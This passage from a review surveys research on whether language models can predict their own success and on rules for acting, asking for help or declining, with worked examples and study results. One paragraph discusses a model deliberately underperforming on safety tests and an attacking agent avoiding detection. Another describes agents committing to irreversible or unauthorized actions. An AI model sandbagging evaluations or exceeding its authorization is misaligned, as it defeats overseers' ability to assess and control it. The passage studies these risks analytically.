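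Enke and Graeber concede that cognitive uncertainty is not a general detector of mistakes. Its link with errors varies widely between tasks, and in some tasks doubtful people are right more often than confident ones. Advising the most doubtful people to change their answers in such a task would lead to more errors. Enke and Graeber would treat doubt as a sign of error only where independent tests agree, such as whether people contradict themselves on repeated questions and whether the pattern grows stronger as the problem becomes more complex.

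## How well language models know their own competence

If you ask a language model how likely it is to succeed, it will reply with a number. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models could partly predict which questions they would answer correctly. Later studies have asked models to predict whether they will complete whole programming tasks, where a failure can cost the user money.

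### Forecasts before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut began *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) with 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They showed each model a task, warned that a failure would be very costly, and asked for the probability that it would solve the task in one attempt. Separately, they had the model attempt the task. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, ranging from Llama 3 (April 2024) to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both late 2025). Reasoning models had to reply without their usual hidden reasoning, which they could have used to solve the task before making the forecast.

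Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this discrimination or better calibrated. Only the Claude family improved steadily on both, and most Claude models still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models. Rabanser and colleagues, whose tests included models from mid-2026, likewise found clearer progress in calibration than in discrimination.

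In the second experiment, each model received nine job offers, one after another, and decided whether to accept each one. If it accepted, it had to write the program, and it earned $1 if the program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. It could look back at its earlier offers, decisions and results. Barkan and colleagues drew the jobs from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, replacing tasks where needed for the two newest models. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable jobs, so half the jobs were solvable. A model would break even on average if it accepted every job, and also if it accepted none. A model that knew its abilities perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

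GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed its forecasts or its choices after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) was accepting only about half the time by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 (early 2025) also did much better by the ninth offer. Every model's average forecast of its own success stayed above 50%, even though half of the jobs were too hard for it.

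The successful models mainly became more selective, and hardly improved at telling solvable jobs from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on 40 of 50 solvable jobs and 20 of 50 unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on all the others. If it accepts every job above 50%, it takes all 100 and breaks even. If it accepts only jobs above 80%, it takes 60, succeeds at 40 and earns $20. Its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases, because only the threshold has changed and not the estimates.

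The instructions also gave the models a strong hint by stating that accepting a job and failing was a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful. Some models could apply this advice to their own record, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would have reached the same conclusion without being told.

### Were the choices rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that all the models chose roughly rationally, given their forecasts. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for the confidence threshold that best separated the jobs a model accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. On this account, the models chose badly only because their forecasts were too high.

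The thresholds also imply a utility function. At the threshold *p*, a model with profit *w* should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*).

If a model that has earned nothing so far accepts only jobs it rates as more than 70% likely to succeed, it must weight a $1 loss 0.7/0.3 = 2.3 times as heavily as a $1 gain. By this measure, all the models were risk-averse.

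The evidence that the models decide rationally is weaker than it looks. Each model wrote its forecast and its decision on the same line, which makes it easy to keep the two consistent. The researchers also cite the fact that every utility function rises with profit, but their formula guarantees this for any thresholds between 0% and 100%. A high threshold could be a correction for forecasts that are too high, rather than a sign of loss aversion. A model whose forecasts are always 20 points too high should accept only jobs it rates above 70%, even if its only goal is to maximize average profit. The same choices could therefore come from a loss-averse model that takes its forecasts at face value or from a less loss-averse one that adjusts them downward.

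Better forecasts would also make some dangerous behaviour easier. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack risks detection whenever an action fails, so it would benefit from knowing in advance which actions will work. They also discuss models that deliberately underperform on safety tests. Suppose a model aims to score 50 out of 100, believes it could solve every task, and fails 50 on purpose. If it can solve only 60% of the tasks, it will score about 30. Its overconfidence makes it miss its target, perhaps by enough for the testers to notice.

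### Confidence during and after longer tasks

Barkan and colleagues' third experiment used 499 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a real program. They tested ten OpenAI and Claude models, from GPT-4o (May 2024) to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model could use tools up to 70 times per task and gave a new forecast after each use.

As the models learned more about each task, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their discrimination fell below its starting point. For several of them, discrimination recovered when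 they reviewed the answer they had submitted. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

An agent's stated confidence may add little to what an observer can already see. In 2026, Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number. A supervisor can tell from the step count alone that an agent still working at step 45 may well fail.

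Kaddour and colleagues compared forecasts made before, during and after the work in February 2026. Besides GPT-5.2-Codex, they tested Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and all three models date from late 2025. The 100 software tasks were demanding, with changes to 107 lines across four files on average. Separate copies of each model judged its attempts. One copy saw only the task and the existing program, others saw the work in progress, and another saw the finished solution. They could read files but couldn't run any tests. Their average forecasts were:

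| When the copy made its forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

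The forecasts erred much more toward overconfidence than underconfidence. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts put it below 30%.

Confidence fell during the work by similar amounts whether the attempt was going to succeed or fail, so the drop did little to show which attempts would fail. For Claude, it fell slightly further on the attempts that succeeded. Claude's forecast of 17% was also too low, and the estimate rose to 61% once the copy saw a finished solution.

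This decline is the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues saw in the Claude Sonnet models. In their experiment, the working model assessed its own progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read a record of the work and told it to consider signs of confusion. That prompt may account for some of the doubt, although the models and tasks also differed.

In a smaller test with 25 tasks, both models rated GPT-5.2-Codex's solutions higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19, so they weren't simply favouring their own work. Some of that preference may have been justified, since GPT solved more of the 100 tasks. Both models were still overconfident about each other's solutions.

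The AUROC figures, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues give them, show how little the forecasts helped to pick out the successful attempts:

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

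Only one of these intervals lies entirely above 0.50. All three models did slightly better before doing the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information. The differences could be due to chance, since there were 100 tasks and Gemini succeeded on only 22.

If the pattern is real, a plausible solution may reassure the reviewer too easily. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the forecast chance of success was 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting and had no reference to check. The reviewer raised the figure to 82% after seeing a sensible-looking solution, but the solution failed.

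### What asking for bugs adds

An ordinary reviewer in this study judged whether the solution was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried telling the reviewer to look for bugs before it gave a probability. In one case, a one-line fix meant to add a field to some search results failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later part of the program would leave the field out.

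The new instruction reduced the calibration error for all three models and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. However, an instruction that made a model subtract 12 points from every forecast would also improve its calibration, even if the model found no bugs. This is roughly what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, whose confidence fell by 12 points on failed solutions and 11 on successful ones. Its calibration error fell only from 0.42 to 0.30, whereas the Platt scaling described earlier reduced it to 0.01.

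The other two models may have found real faults. Gemini's confidence fell by 18 points on failed solutions and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8, though neither difference was statistically significant. A drop in confidence can help a user find the good solutions only if it is larger for the failed ones.

Rescaling can't create one. Suppose a reviewer gave 40 solutions a 90% chance of working, and 15 of them worked. The reviewer gave another 60 solutions a 60% chance, and 20 of those worked. The best correction would change the 90% to about 38% and the 60% to about 33%. A manager who saw the corrected figures would know to check every solution before using it. But she still couldn't find the 35 that worked, because each has the same score as many that didn't. To find them, she would need new evidence about the individual solutions, such as the results of running them.

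### Judging that a tool is unnecessary

In the contract experiment, the models gave a forecast and a decision together. Other researchers asked for the judgement and the action separately, and found that the two often don't match.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, studied whether models can judge when they need an outside tool. A model should be able to name the capital of France unaided, but it has to look up today's weather there. In their benchmark, KAPRO, the model first lists the tools a task requires, without starting the task. In a separate run, it does the task and can use any tools it chooses. The researchers score the listed tools and the used tools separately against the correct set, dividing the number of tools that appear in both sets by the number that appear in either.

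In June 2026 they reported results for 18 models on 1,076 tasks, of which 398 required no tools. On those 398, a model gets full marks for listing or using none, and zero otherwise. Four of the models show how differently judgement and action can be related:

| Model | Said no tool was needed | Used no tool | Right judgement, wrong action | Wrong judgement, right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 27% | 52% | 8% | 32% |
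| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 94% | 59% | 39% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 68% | 33% | 45% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33% | 17% | 25% | 10% |

GPT-5 almost always recognized that it needed no tool but still used one on about four tasks in ten. GPT-4.1 tended to ask for tools in advance and then manage without them.

On the 310 tasks that required a tool for every part, all the models scored at least 96% when naming the tools. For some models, this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. For example, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B (2025) scored 99% on those tasks but only 8% on the tasks that needed no tools, roughly as if it had asked for tools every time. On the 368 tasks that required tools for only some parts, the models scored between 51% and 86%.

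Using a tool unnecessarily is also not always a mistake, since a model may reasonably double-check an answer when checking takes little effort. Li, Yue and colleagues decided which tasks needed tools using general rules about what language models can do, and didn't establish what each model could do unaided. They also used GPT-5 to help construct the benchmark, which may have favoured that model. Knowing that a task needs a weather service is a narrower skill than knowing how likely one is to complete it.

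### Answering more often without believing more

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, reports a wider gap between belief and action. Aggarwal tested twelve models, including 2026 releases such as Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model had to advise a client on whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. It could give a probability, search the web, or tell the client that nobody could reliably predict the outcome.

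| What the model saw | How often it gave a probability |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| The same kind of panel for a different company | 3.5% |

Between the first row and the third, the models became far more willing to answer but not much more confident. The average distance of their stated probabilities from 50% rose from 4.7 points to 7.7.

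The models could also recognize the problem when prompted. Aggarwal told them to decide first whether the question was predictable. With the full panel, they called it unpredictable 90% of the time and almost never gave a probability after saying so. The instruction cut the share of answers from 54% to 10%. An equally long instruction to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 48%.

The 54% overstates the harm, though, because it includes answers such as 52%, which are reasonable to give a client when the outcome is close to a coin toss. If we count only probabilities at least 15 points from 50%, the figure falls to 7.5%. Still, when the models gave prices a 55% to 65% chance of rising, prices rose only 35% of the time. But there were only 40 such cases, and the models usually agreed with one another, so a few market reversals could have produced this result.

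In another test, Aggarwal replaced all the figures on the panel with figures from other dates. The models gave a probability 37% of the time, compared with 38% for a genuine panel and 25% for a shorter one. Three Claude models accounted for about three quarters of the increase from the short panel to the full ones, going from 1% with the short panel to 40% with either full one. Two other models changed less, while four never gave a probability and three nearly always did, whichever panel they were given.

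Checking only stated probabilities would miss this kind of change. In the pump example, a longer printout of sensor readings might make a model more likely to recommend a repair, even if the probability it gave for a minor fault hardly changed. The staff would have to track how often the model makes a recommendation as well as its stated confidence.

### Probabilities over a list of actions

Some recent systems take a description of the situation and a list of possible actions, and return a probability for each action instead of writing text. This is the closest practical equivalent to asking a model how likely each action is to be the right one. In October 2026, *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) compared 17 of these systems, nearly all released that year. It used GPT-6.1 Sol, a slower reasoning model, as a reference.

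The main test had 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other settings. The researchers asked each system what to do next and, in separate requests, asked it factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had worked. For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

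That range is less striking given how often the systems got all the facts right. Gemma-4-31B did so in 89% of situations, and those situations accounted for 81% of its wrong choices. It did choose better when it had the facts right, choosing wrongly 17% of the time compared with 32% when it didn't. The factual questions may also have left out something the decision depended on.

To rule that out, Li, Krishnan and Padman built 1,200 situations in which the facts determine the correct action. Each comes with four rules in order, and the correct action is given by the first rule whose condition holds, or by a default if none does. JEV, a commercial system, answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and it always chose the correct action when it received the facts as a short list. When it had to both find the same facts scattered through the full history and apply the rules, it chose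 correctly only 79% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the request raised this to 97%.

In the customer-service tests, the researchers changed one detail in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV and three other strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, but they changed their action in only 22% to 57% of the 83 cases, depending on the system.

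Calibration varied more than accuracy did. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly 79% of the time with an average confidence of 98%, while Vega-27B chose correctly 78% of the time with an average confidence of 51%. A company that sent every decision below 70% confidence to a person would send almost none of Gemma's and probably most of Vega's. Cygnet, whose design includes a calibration step, had a calibration error of 2.6%, compared with 19.1% for Gemma and 26.6% for Vega. So not all systems built on language models are overconfident, and overconfidence depends partly on how developers extract a probability from the model.

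### Rewarding honest confidence

A model that earns rewards only for correct answers has no incentive to admit doubt. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, add a reward for accurate confidence. If *c* is the model's confidence and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this reward is

1 − (*Y* − *c*)².

A model that is right with probability *p* and states confidence *c* scores 1 − *p*(1 − *c*)² − (1 − *p*)*c*² on average, which is highest when *c* equals *p*. For example, a model that gets 60% of its questions right averages 0.76 if it always states 60%, 0.67 if it always states 90%, and 0.60 if it always claims certainty.

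Unlike rescaling, this reward also encourages discrimination. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the questions in one half and 30% in the other. If it learned to tell the two halves apart and stated those figures as its confidence, it would earn 0.85.

If the confidence reward were used alone, a model could earn the full reward every time by deliberately answering wrongly and stating a confidence of zero. Fan and colleagues avoid this by splitting each response into two parts. The model first works out an answer, then writes an assessment of how reliable it is. The reward for correctness trains only the first part, and the reward for confidence trains only the second. The confidence figure comes from the relative weight the model gives to two symbols, H and L. This weight is continuous, so training can also adjust the figure directly.

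Fan and colleagues trained teams of agents in which one agent passes its answer and confidence to another, which can rely on the answer or search for more evidence. To teach the second agent to use the confidence figure, they hid it, saw which parts of that agent's response became more or less likely, and gave those parts more weight in training. In October 2026, they reported better accuracy and calibration for both agents on web research, logic and mathematics questions. When they altered the first agent's confidence, the second agent's decisions changed.

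A program can check the answers to these tasks, so the rewards are easy to supply. That would be harder for work whose success is disputed or takes months to become clear. The models also state their confidence only after answering, so the results don't show that the same training would produce good forecasts before the work starts.

Training can also teach a model when to decline a question. Aggarwal trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B (2024), to decline unpredictable questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. It then declined all 40 of the original share-price questions, and the training carried over to questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather. But the improvement held only when the response format allowed the model to reason. Under a stricter format, one version trained on slightly fewer cases gave a probability for all 48 unpredictable questions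 it received. A plant that trained a model this way but allowed it to reply only "repair" or "replace" might lose the benefit.

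## Setting the rule for acting, asking or declining

A model with an accurate estimate of its chance of success still needs a rule for deciding whether to attempt the task alone, ask for help, or decline.

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure costs 4 and declining is worth 0. The model can also ask a helper who always succeeds, at a cost of 0.5 in the helper's time, so asking is worth 0.5. If the model's own chance of success is *p*, acting alone is worth

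*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4 = 5*p* − 4.

If a successful action gains 1 point, a failed one loses 4, and asking gains 0.5, then acting alone is better than asking on average only when the probability of success, *p*, is above 90%. A model with 95% confidence but a 60% success rate would act alone and lose an average of 1 point per task, when asking would have gained 0.5.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives the general formula. If a wrong action costs *c*ᵥᵥ more than a right one, and asking costs *c*ₗ, the threshold is 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*ᵥᵥ. In the example, a failure is 5 worse than a success and asking costs 0.5, so the threshold is 1 − 0.5/5 = 90%. If a failure cost 49 instead of 4, the threshold would be 99%. The paper also proves that a constant bias in the model's confidence raises the average cost, and a larger bias raises it more. In the example, a model whose confidence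 is ten points too high would act alone on tasks where its true chance of success is 85%, gaining 0.25 on average when it could have gained 0.5 by asking.

### Helpers who make mistakes or have no time

The formula's only penalty for asking is the helper's time, and it assumes that the helper is right. If the helper succeeds with probability *h*, asking is worth 5*h* − 4 minus the penalty for asking. When the result is negative, declining is better than asking.

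| Helper | Helper's success rate | Cost of asking | Value of asking | Act alone above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% | Ask |
| Fallible | 95% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | Ask |
| Slow | 100% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 84% | Ask |
| Overloaded | 95% | 1.0 | −0.25 | 80% | Decline |

A worse helper lowers the threshold, so the model should take on riskier tasks by itself. The threshold stops falling at 80%, because below that level acting alone is worth less than declining.

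The penalty for asking also depends on how many other questions are waiting. If a mechanic can answer 20 questions a day and the model sends 40, each extra question delays the rest, and the penalty should include that delay.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Rules for rejecting uncertain cases go back to 1957 and 1970 papers by Chow, an early pattern recognition researcher. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states his rule formally. For each case, the classifier finds the answer with the lowest expected loss. It gives that answer if the expected loss is below the loss from rejecting the case, and rejects the case if it is above. The earlier advice to open the pump's casing if that costs less than the expected regret of repair follows the same rule.

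*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2. The model should answer "yes" if the probability of yes is above 80%, "no" if it is below 20%, and reject anything in between. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. But, as with the pump, an error in the probability matters only if it puts the case on the wrong side of a threshold.

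Chow's rule uses one fixed cost for every rejected case. In learning to defer, the model also takes into account how well the helper would do on this particular case. Suppose the model has an 88% chance of repairing a common pump and the mechanic never fails with that type. On a rare pump, the model's chance is 84% and the mechanic's is 75%. With the utilities above, the values are:

| Pump | Act alone | Ask the mechanic |
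|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Rare | 0.2 | −0.75 |

The model should ask about the common pump, even though it is more confident about that one. If it asked whenever its confidence fell below 86%, it would make the wrong choice both times.

A model needs records of the helper's results as well as its own to learn such a rule. Those records can mislead, because the helper's success rate depends on which cases the helper receives. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, note that a more selective rule may send reviewers harder cases. For example, a mechanic who sees only the worst pumps could look less skilled than the model.

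### Error against coverage

A company with a fixed number of reviewers and no agreed price for their time can look at how the error rate changes with coverage, the share of cases the model handles without deferring. To do this, it sorts past cases from most to least confident and calculates the error rate among the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. The error rate falls as coverage falls if the model's confidence is informative, and stays roughly flat if it is useless.

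The model from the first section succeeded on 30 of 50 easier tasks and 5 of 50 harder ones. The curve is the same whether its stated confidence is 60% on the easier tasks and 10% on the harder ones, or 95% and 80%. In both cases the error rate is 40% at half coverage and 65% at full coverage. If a helper takes exactly 50 tasks, the model hands over the harder 50 either way. Franc and his co-authors prove more generally that, for a fixed coverage, a score only needs to rank cases correctly by expected loss, with ties at the cut-off broken at random.

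A cost-based threshold needs more than the right order. With the utilities above, the total values for the 100 tasks are:

| Rule | Model states 60% and 10% | Model states 95% and 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Helper takes the 50 least confident tasks | −25 | −25 |
| Model asks whenever confidence is below 90% | 50 | −25 |

The calibrated model would ask about every task. We can also tell from its figures that a helper with time for only 50 tasks is not enough, which we couldn't tell from the ranking. The overconfident model could do equally well if somebody used its past results to move the cut-off above 95%, but that amounts to calibrating it at the one point that determines whether it asks.

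Franc and colleagues note that it can be hard to set a cost for rejection when errors and rejections are measured in different units, such as harm to patients and minutes of a doctor's time. A hospital could instead set the highest error rate it will accept among the cases the model handles alone, and then maximize coverage, the share of cases handled that way. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule is a cut-off on expected loss whether the hospital fixes a cost, an error rate or a coverage. A hospital that decides how many cases a doctor will review therefore implicitly sets a cost for rejection, even if it says it cannot put a value on her time.

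### Whether language models keep to a threshold

In April 2026, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on real decisions people had made, such as whether to approve a loan or cancel a hotel booking. Each model predicted the person's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. To separate this choice from the model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers supplied an accuracy figure, for example by telling the model that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved.

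They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half of its cases. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. For two other models the estimate was above 100%, which suggests that they would hand over most cases even if they were certain to be right. The prompt gave no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong in itself. But a company that replaced one model with another from the same family could give its reviewers far more or far less work.

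The researchers next told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as asking, which makes the right threshold 75%. The table gives the share of cases in which the model made the right choice between acting and asking:

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No costs given | 65% | 62% |
| Costs given | 76% | 64% |
| More reasoning | 73% | 62% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 87% | 79% |

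They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read off the accuracy figure and calculated the expected cost. It then made almost no mistakes, even on film recommendations, which were not in the training examples. When they removed the accuracy figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to apply the threshold, but not to estimate the probability to compare with it.

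### How much review a target requires

Chatrath and colleagues, who mostly work at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits in September 2026. An audit might ask whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The system searched the patient's records, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. A rule then accepted confident verdicts and sent the rest to a clinician. If *c* is the coverage, *a* the accuracy of the accepted verdicts and *h* the clinician's accuracy, the combined accuracy is

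*c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

They used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to check whether the combined accuracy was at least 76%, with 95% confidence. Four of the systems illustrate the results:

| System | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent for review | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% | 85.6% |
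| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 10.9% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% | 90.0% |

GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review. Sonnet's confidence was better at identifying its mistakes. The formula implies that about 84% of Sonnet's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. GLM-5.2 failed the check because its margin over the target was too small to rule out luck. Gemini used only five different confidence figures, and no cut-off among them met the requirement without sending everything for review.

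The comparison at one target is rough, as Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen ranked its verdicts better, yet Qwen sent 62% of cases for review while MiniMax sent 34%. The nearest cut-off available to Qwen was much stricter than the target required.

The bigger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, whichever cases they received. They also calculated that reviewers would need to be right at least 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 to pass, and 81% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could compare those figures with its own staff's accuracy before relying on the result.

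### Passing single steps to a stronger model

An agent makes many small decisions during a task, and its helper can be another model. In September 2026, Wu and Lim (2026), in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents*, used JEV, the commercial system that returns a probability for each action on a list. If JEV's confidence reached a set level, the agent took the step that JEV chose. Otherwise the agent called a larger and slower model, Qwen3.8-Max. On 100 simulated tasks, the results were:

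| Confidence needed to act without the larger model | Tasks completed | Calls to the larger model per task |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model takes every step | 88% | 4.10 |
| 50% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 70% | 91% | 1.30 |
| 90% | 88% | 2.18 |

Asking more often did not help, as the fallible-helper calculation would predict if the larger model was no better at the steps it took over. But the sample is too small to be sure. When Wu and Lim ran the larger model alone twice, it completed 88 tasks the first time and 91 the second.

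The advantage disappeared on 60 tasks from an outside benchmark. The combination completed 85% at about 6 cents per task, while a small model that decided for itself when to call the larger one completed 92% at about 4 cents per task. The difference in success could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to prefer the separate confidence score.

### Warning signs other than confidence

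Confidence may also be the wrong signal. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (October 2026), Zheng, Yao and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on 400 invented healthcare cases, built from 40 hand-written scenarios. For example, a model might have to draft a reply to a patient whose latest message mentioned chest pain. It could answer, ask for clarification, decline, or escalate the case to a clinician.

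A correct decision about whether to escalate earned 1 point, an unnecessary escalation lost 1 and a missed escalation lost 5. With these scores, a model should escalate whenever the chance that a case requires it is above 25%. The researchers told the models that missing an escalation was worse than making an unnecessary one, but the models still missed 32% to 97% of the cases that required one. The best of the five models chose an acceptable action in 97% of cases with complete and consistent information.

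The models' average confidence was between 83% and 95%, and it hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. The best rule found using 80 cases and confidence alone left every model's decisions unchanged.

They then added simple text searches for contradictions, missing information and dangerous symptoms. A rule that combined these searches with stated confidence cut missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, while escalating 7% to 17% of the cases that didn't require it. The searches alone did equally well for four models and better for the fifth, so stated confidence added no consistent benefit.

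The result is much weaker evidence for the text searches. One author decided which cases required escalation, and whoever wrote the searches knew the scenarios. When the researchers reworded 30 phrases that the searches had caught, for example replacing "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", the searches missed all 30. A hospital would need a more robust way to recognize the same warning signs. The test also left out large commercial models, whose confidence might be more informative.

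### A guarantee for human review

A threshold chosen from past cases can become outdated when the model learns from its reviewers. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, describe a system called CARE that keeps a guarantee while it learns. It works on yes-or-no decisions, in four steps:

1. It uses past reviews to learn where the model tends to disagree with people, and corrects the model's answer and confidence for similar cases.
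2. It compares the corrected confidence with a threshold calculated from earlier reviewed cases. Those cases are not a random sample, so it weights them to allow for how it selected them.
3. It sends the case to a person if the confidence is too low.
4. It also sends some other cases to a person because the answers would help it learn.

CARE comes with a proof that the chance of a wrong final decision stays within a chosen limit at every point in the process. In a test on videos of workplace hazards, with the limit at 5%, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to a person, compared with 57.1% for a method that calibrated the model's original confidence once and never updated it.

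This 5% limit covers the model and its reviewers together, like the guarantee for KnowNo, the robot system that asks for help. With 21.7% of cases going to a person who is always right, the model could be wrong on 6.4% of the cases it decides and still meet the limit.

The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as old ones and that the human reviewer never makes a mistake. The experiments used the dataset's correct labels in place of a human reviewer. If real reviewers got 5% of their cases wrong, they would add about one percentage point to the overall error rate in the hazard test.

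### Approval without inspection

If a model asks too often, its reviewers may start approving its work without checking it. Zheng and colleagues warn that unnecessary escalations could cause such alert fatigue among clinicians, although they did not measure it.

The utilities from the start of the section show what this does to the rule. Suppose a reviewer examines only a share *v* of the tasks she receives, always puts those right, and approves the rest unread. A task she hasn't read succeeds only if the model would have succeeded anyway, so the overall chance of success after asking is *v* + (1 − *v*) × *p*. The best choice then depends on *v* as well as the model's own chance of success:

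| Share the reviewer examines | Act alone | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | above 90% | below 90% | never |
| 80% | above 87.5% | 50% to 87.5% | below 50% |
| 50% | above 80% | never | below 80% |

If the reviewer is inattentive, the model should decline the tasks it is most likely to get wrong, because she might approve a bad result. If she examines only half of what the model sends her, asking is never worthwhile.

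A reviewer with limited time can catch more mistakes when a model asks her to check fewer reports. Suppose she can read 20 reports a day. The model produces 100, of which ten are faulty, and eight of the faulty ones are among the 25 it is least confident about. If it sends all 100 and she reads 20 at random, she will find two faulty reports on average. If it sends only those 25 and she again reads 20 at random, she will find more than six on average.

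### Competence without permission

A model can also be very likely to succeed at a task it isn't authorized to do. Suppose a robot has a 99% chance of replacing a pump correctly, but the work order covers only an inspection. The formula gives acting alone a value of 0.95 and asking a value of 0.5. The robot would still be wrong to start the replacement, even if its competence estimate were perfectly calibrated.

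Wu and Lim's tests suggest that a system can be good at choosing an action but poor at judging whether to act at all. On a public benchmark, JEV chose the right software function in 98.4% of 1,800 decisions, but it correctly decided whether to call any function in only 52 of 100 cases. Its average confidence in the mistaken calls was 78%, so a 70% threshold would have let many of them through. That benchmark mostly tests whether a function is relevant to a request, which is not quite the same as whether the system has permission to call it.

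A second experiment comes closer, because some of its decisions depended on whether the agent had enough authority or information to go ahead. JEV made 208 mistakes in 1,440 decisions, and 192 of them were about whether an action was too risky or needed clarification first. It made none in 720 routine decisions, such as choosing a tool. In a further test, Wu and Lim varied one of the wrong options on the list. JEV wrongly committed to something irreversible in 10% of decisions when that option was an irreversible action, compared with 1.7% when it was a request for more information. Accuracy was almost the same, at 83% and 84%, so tracking accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

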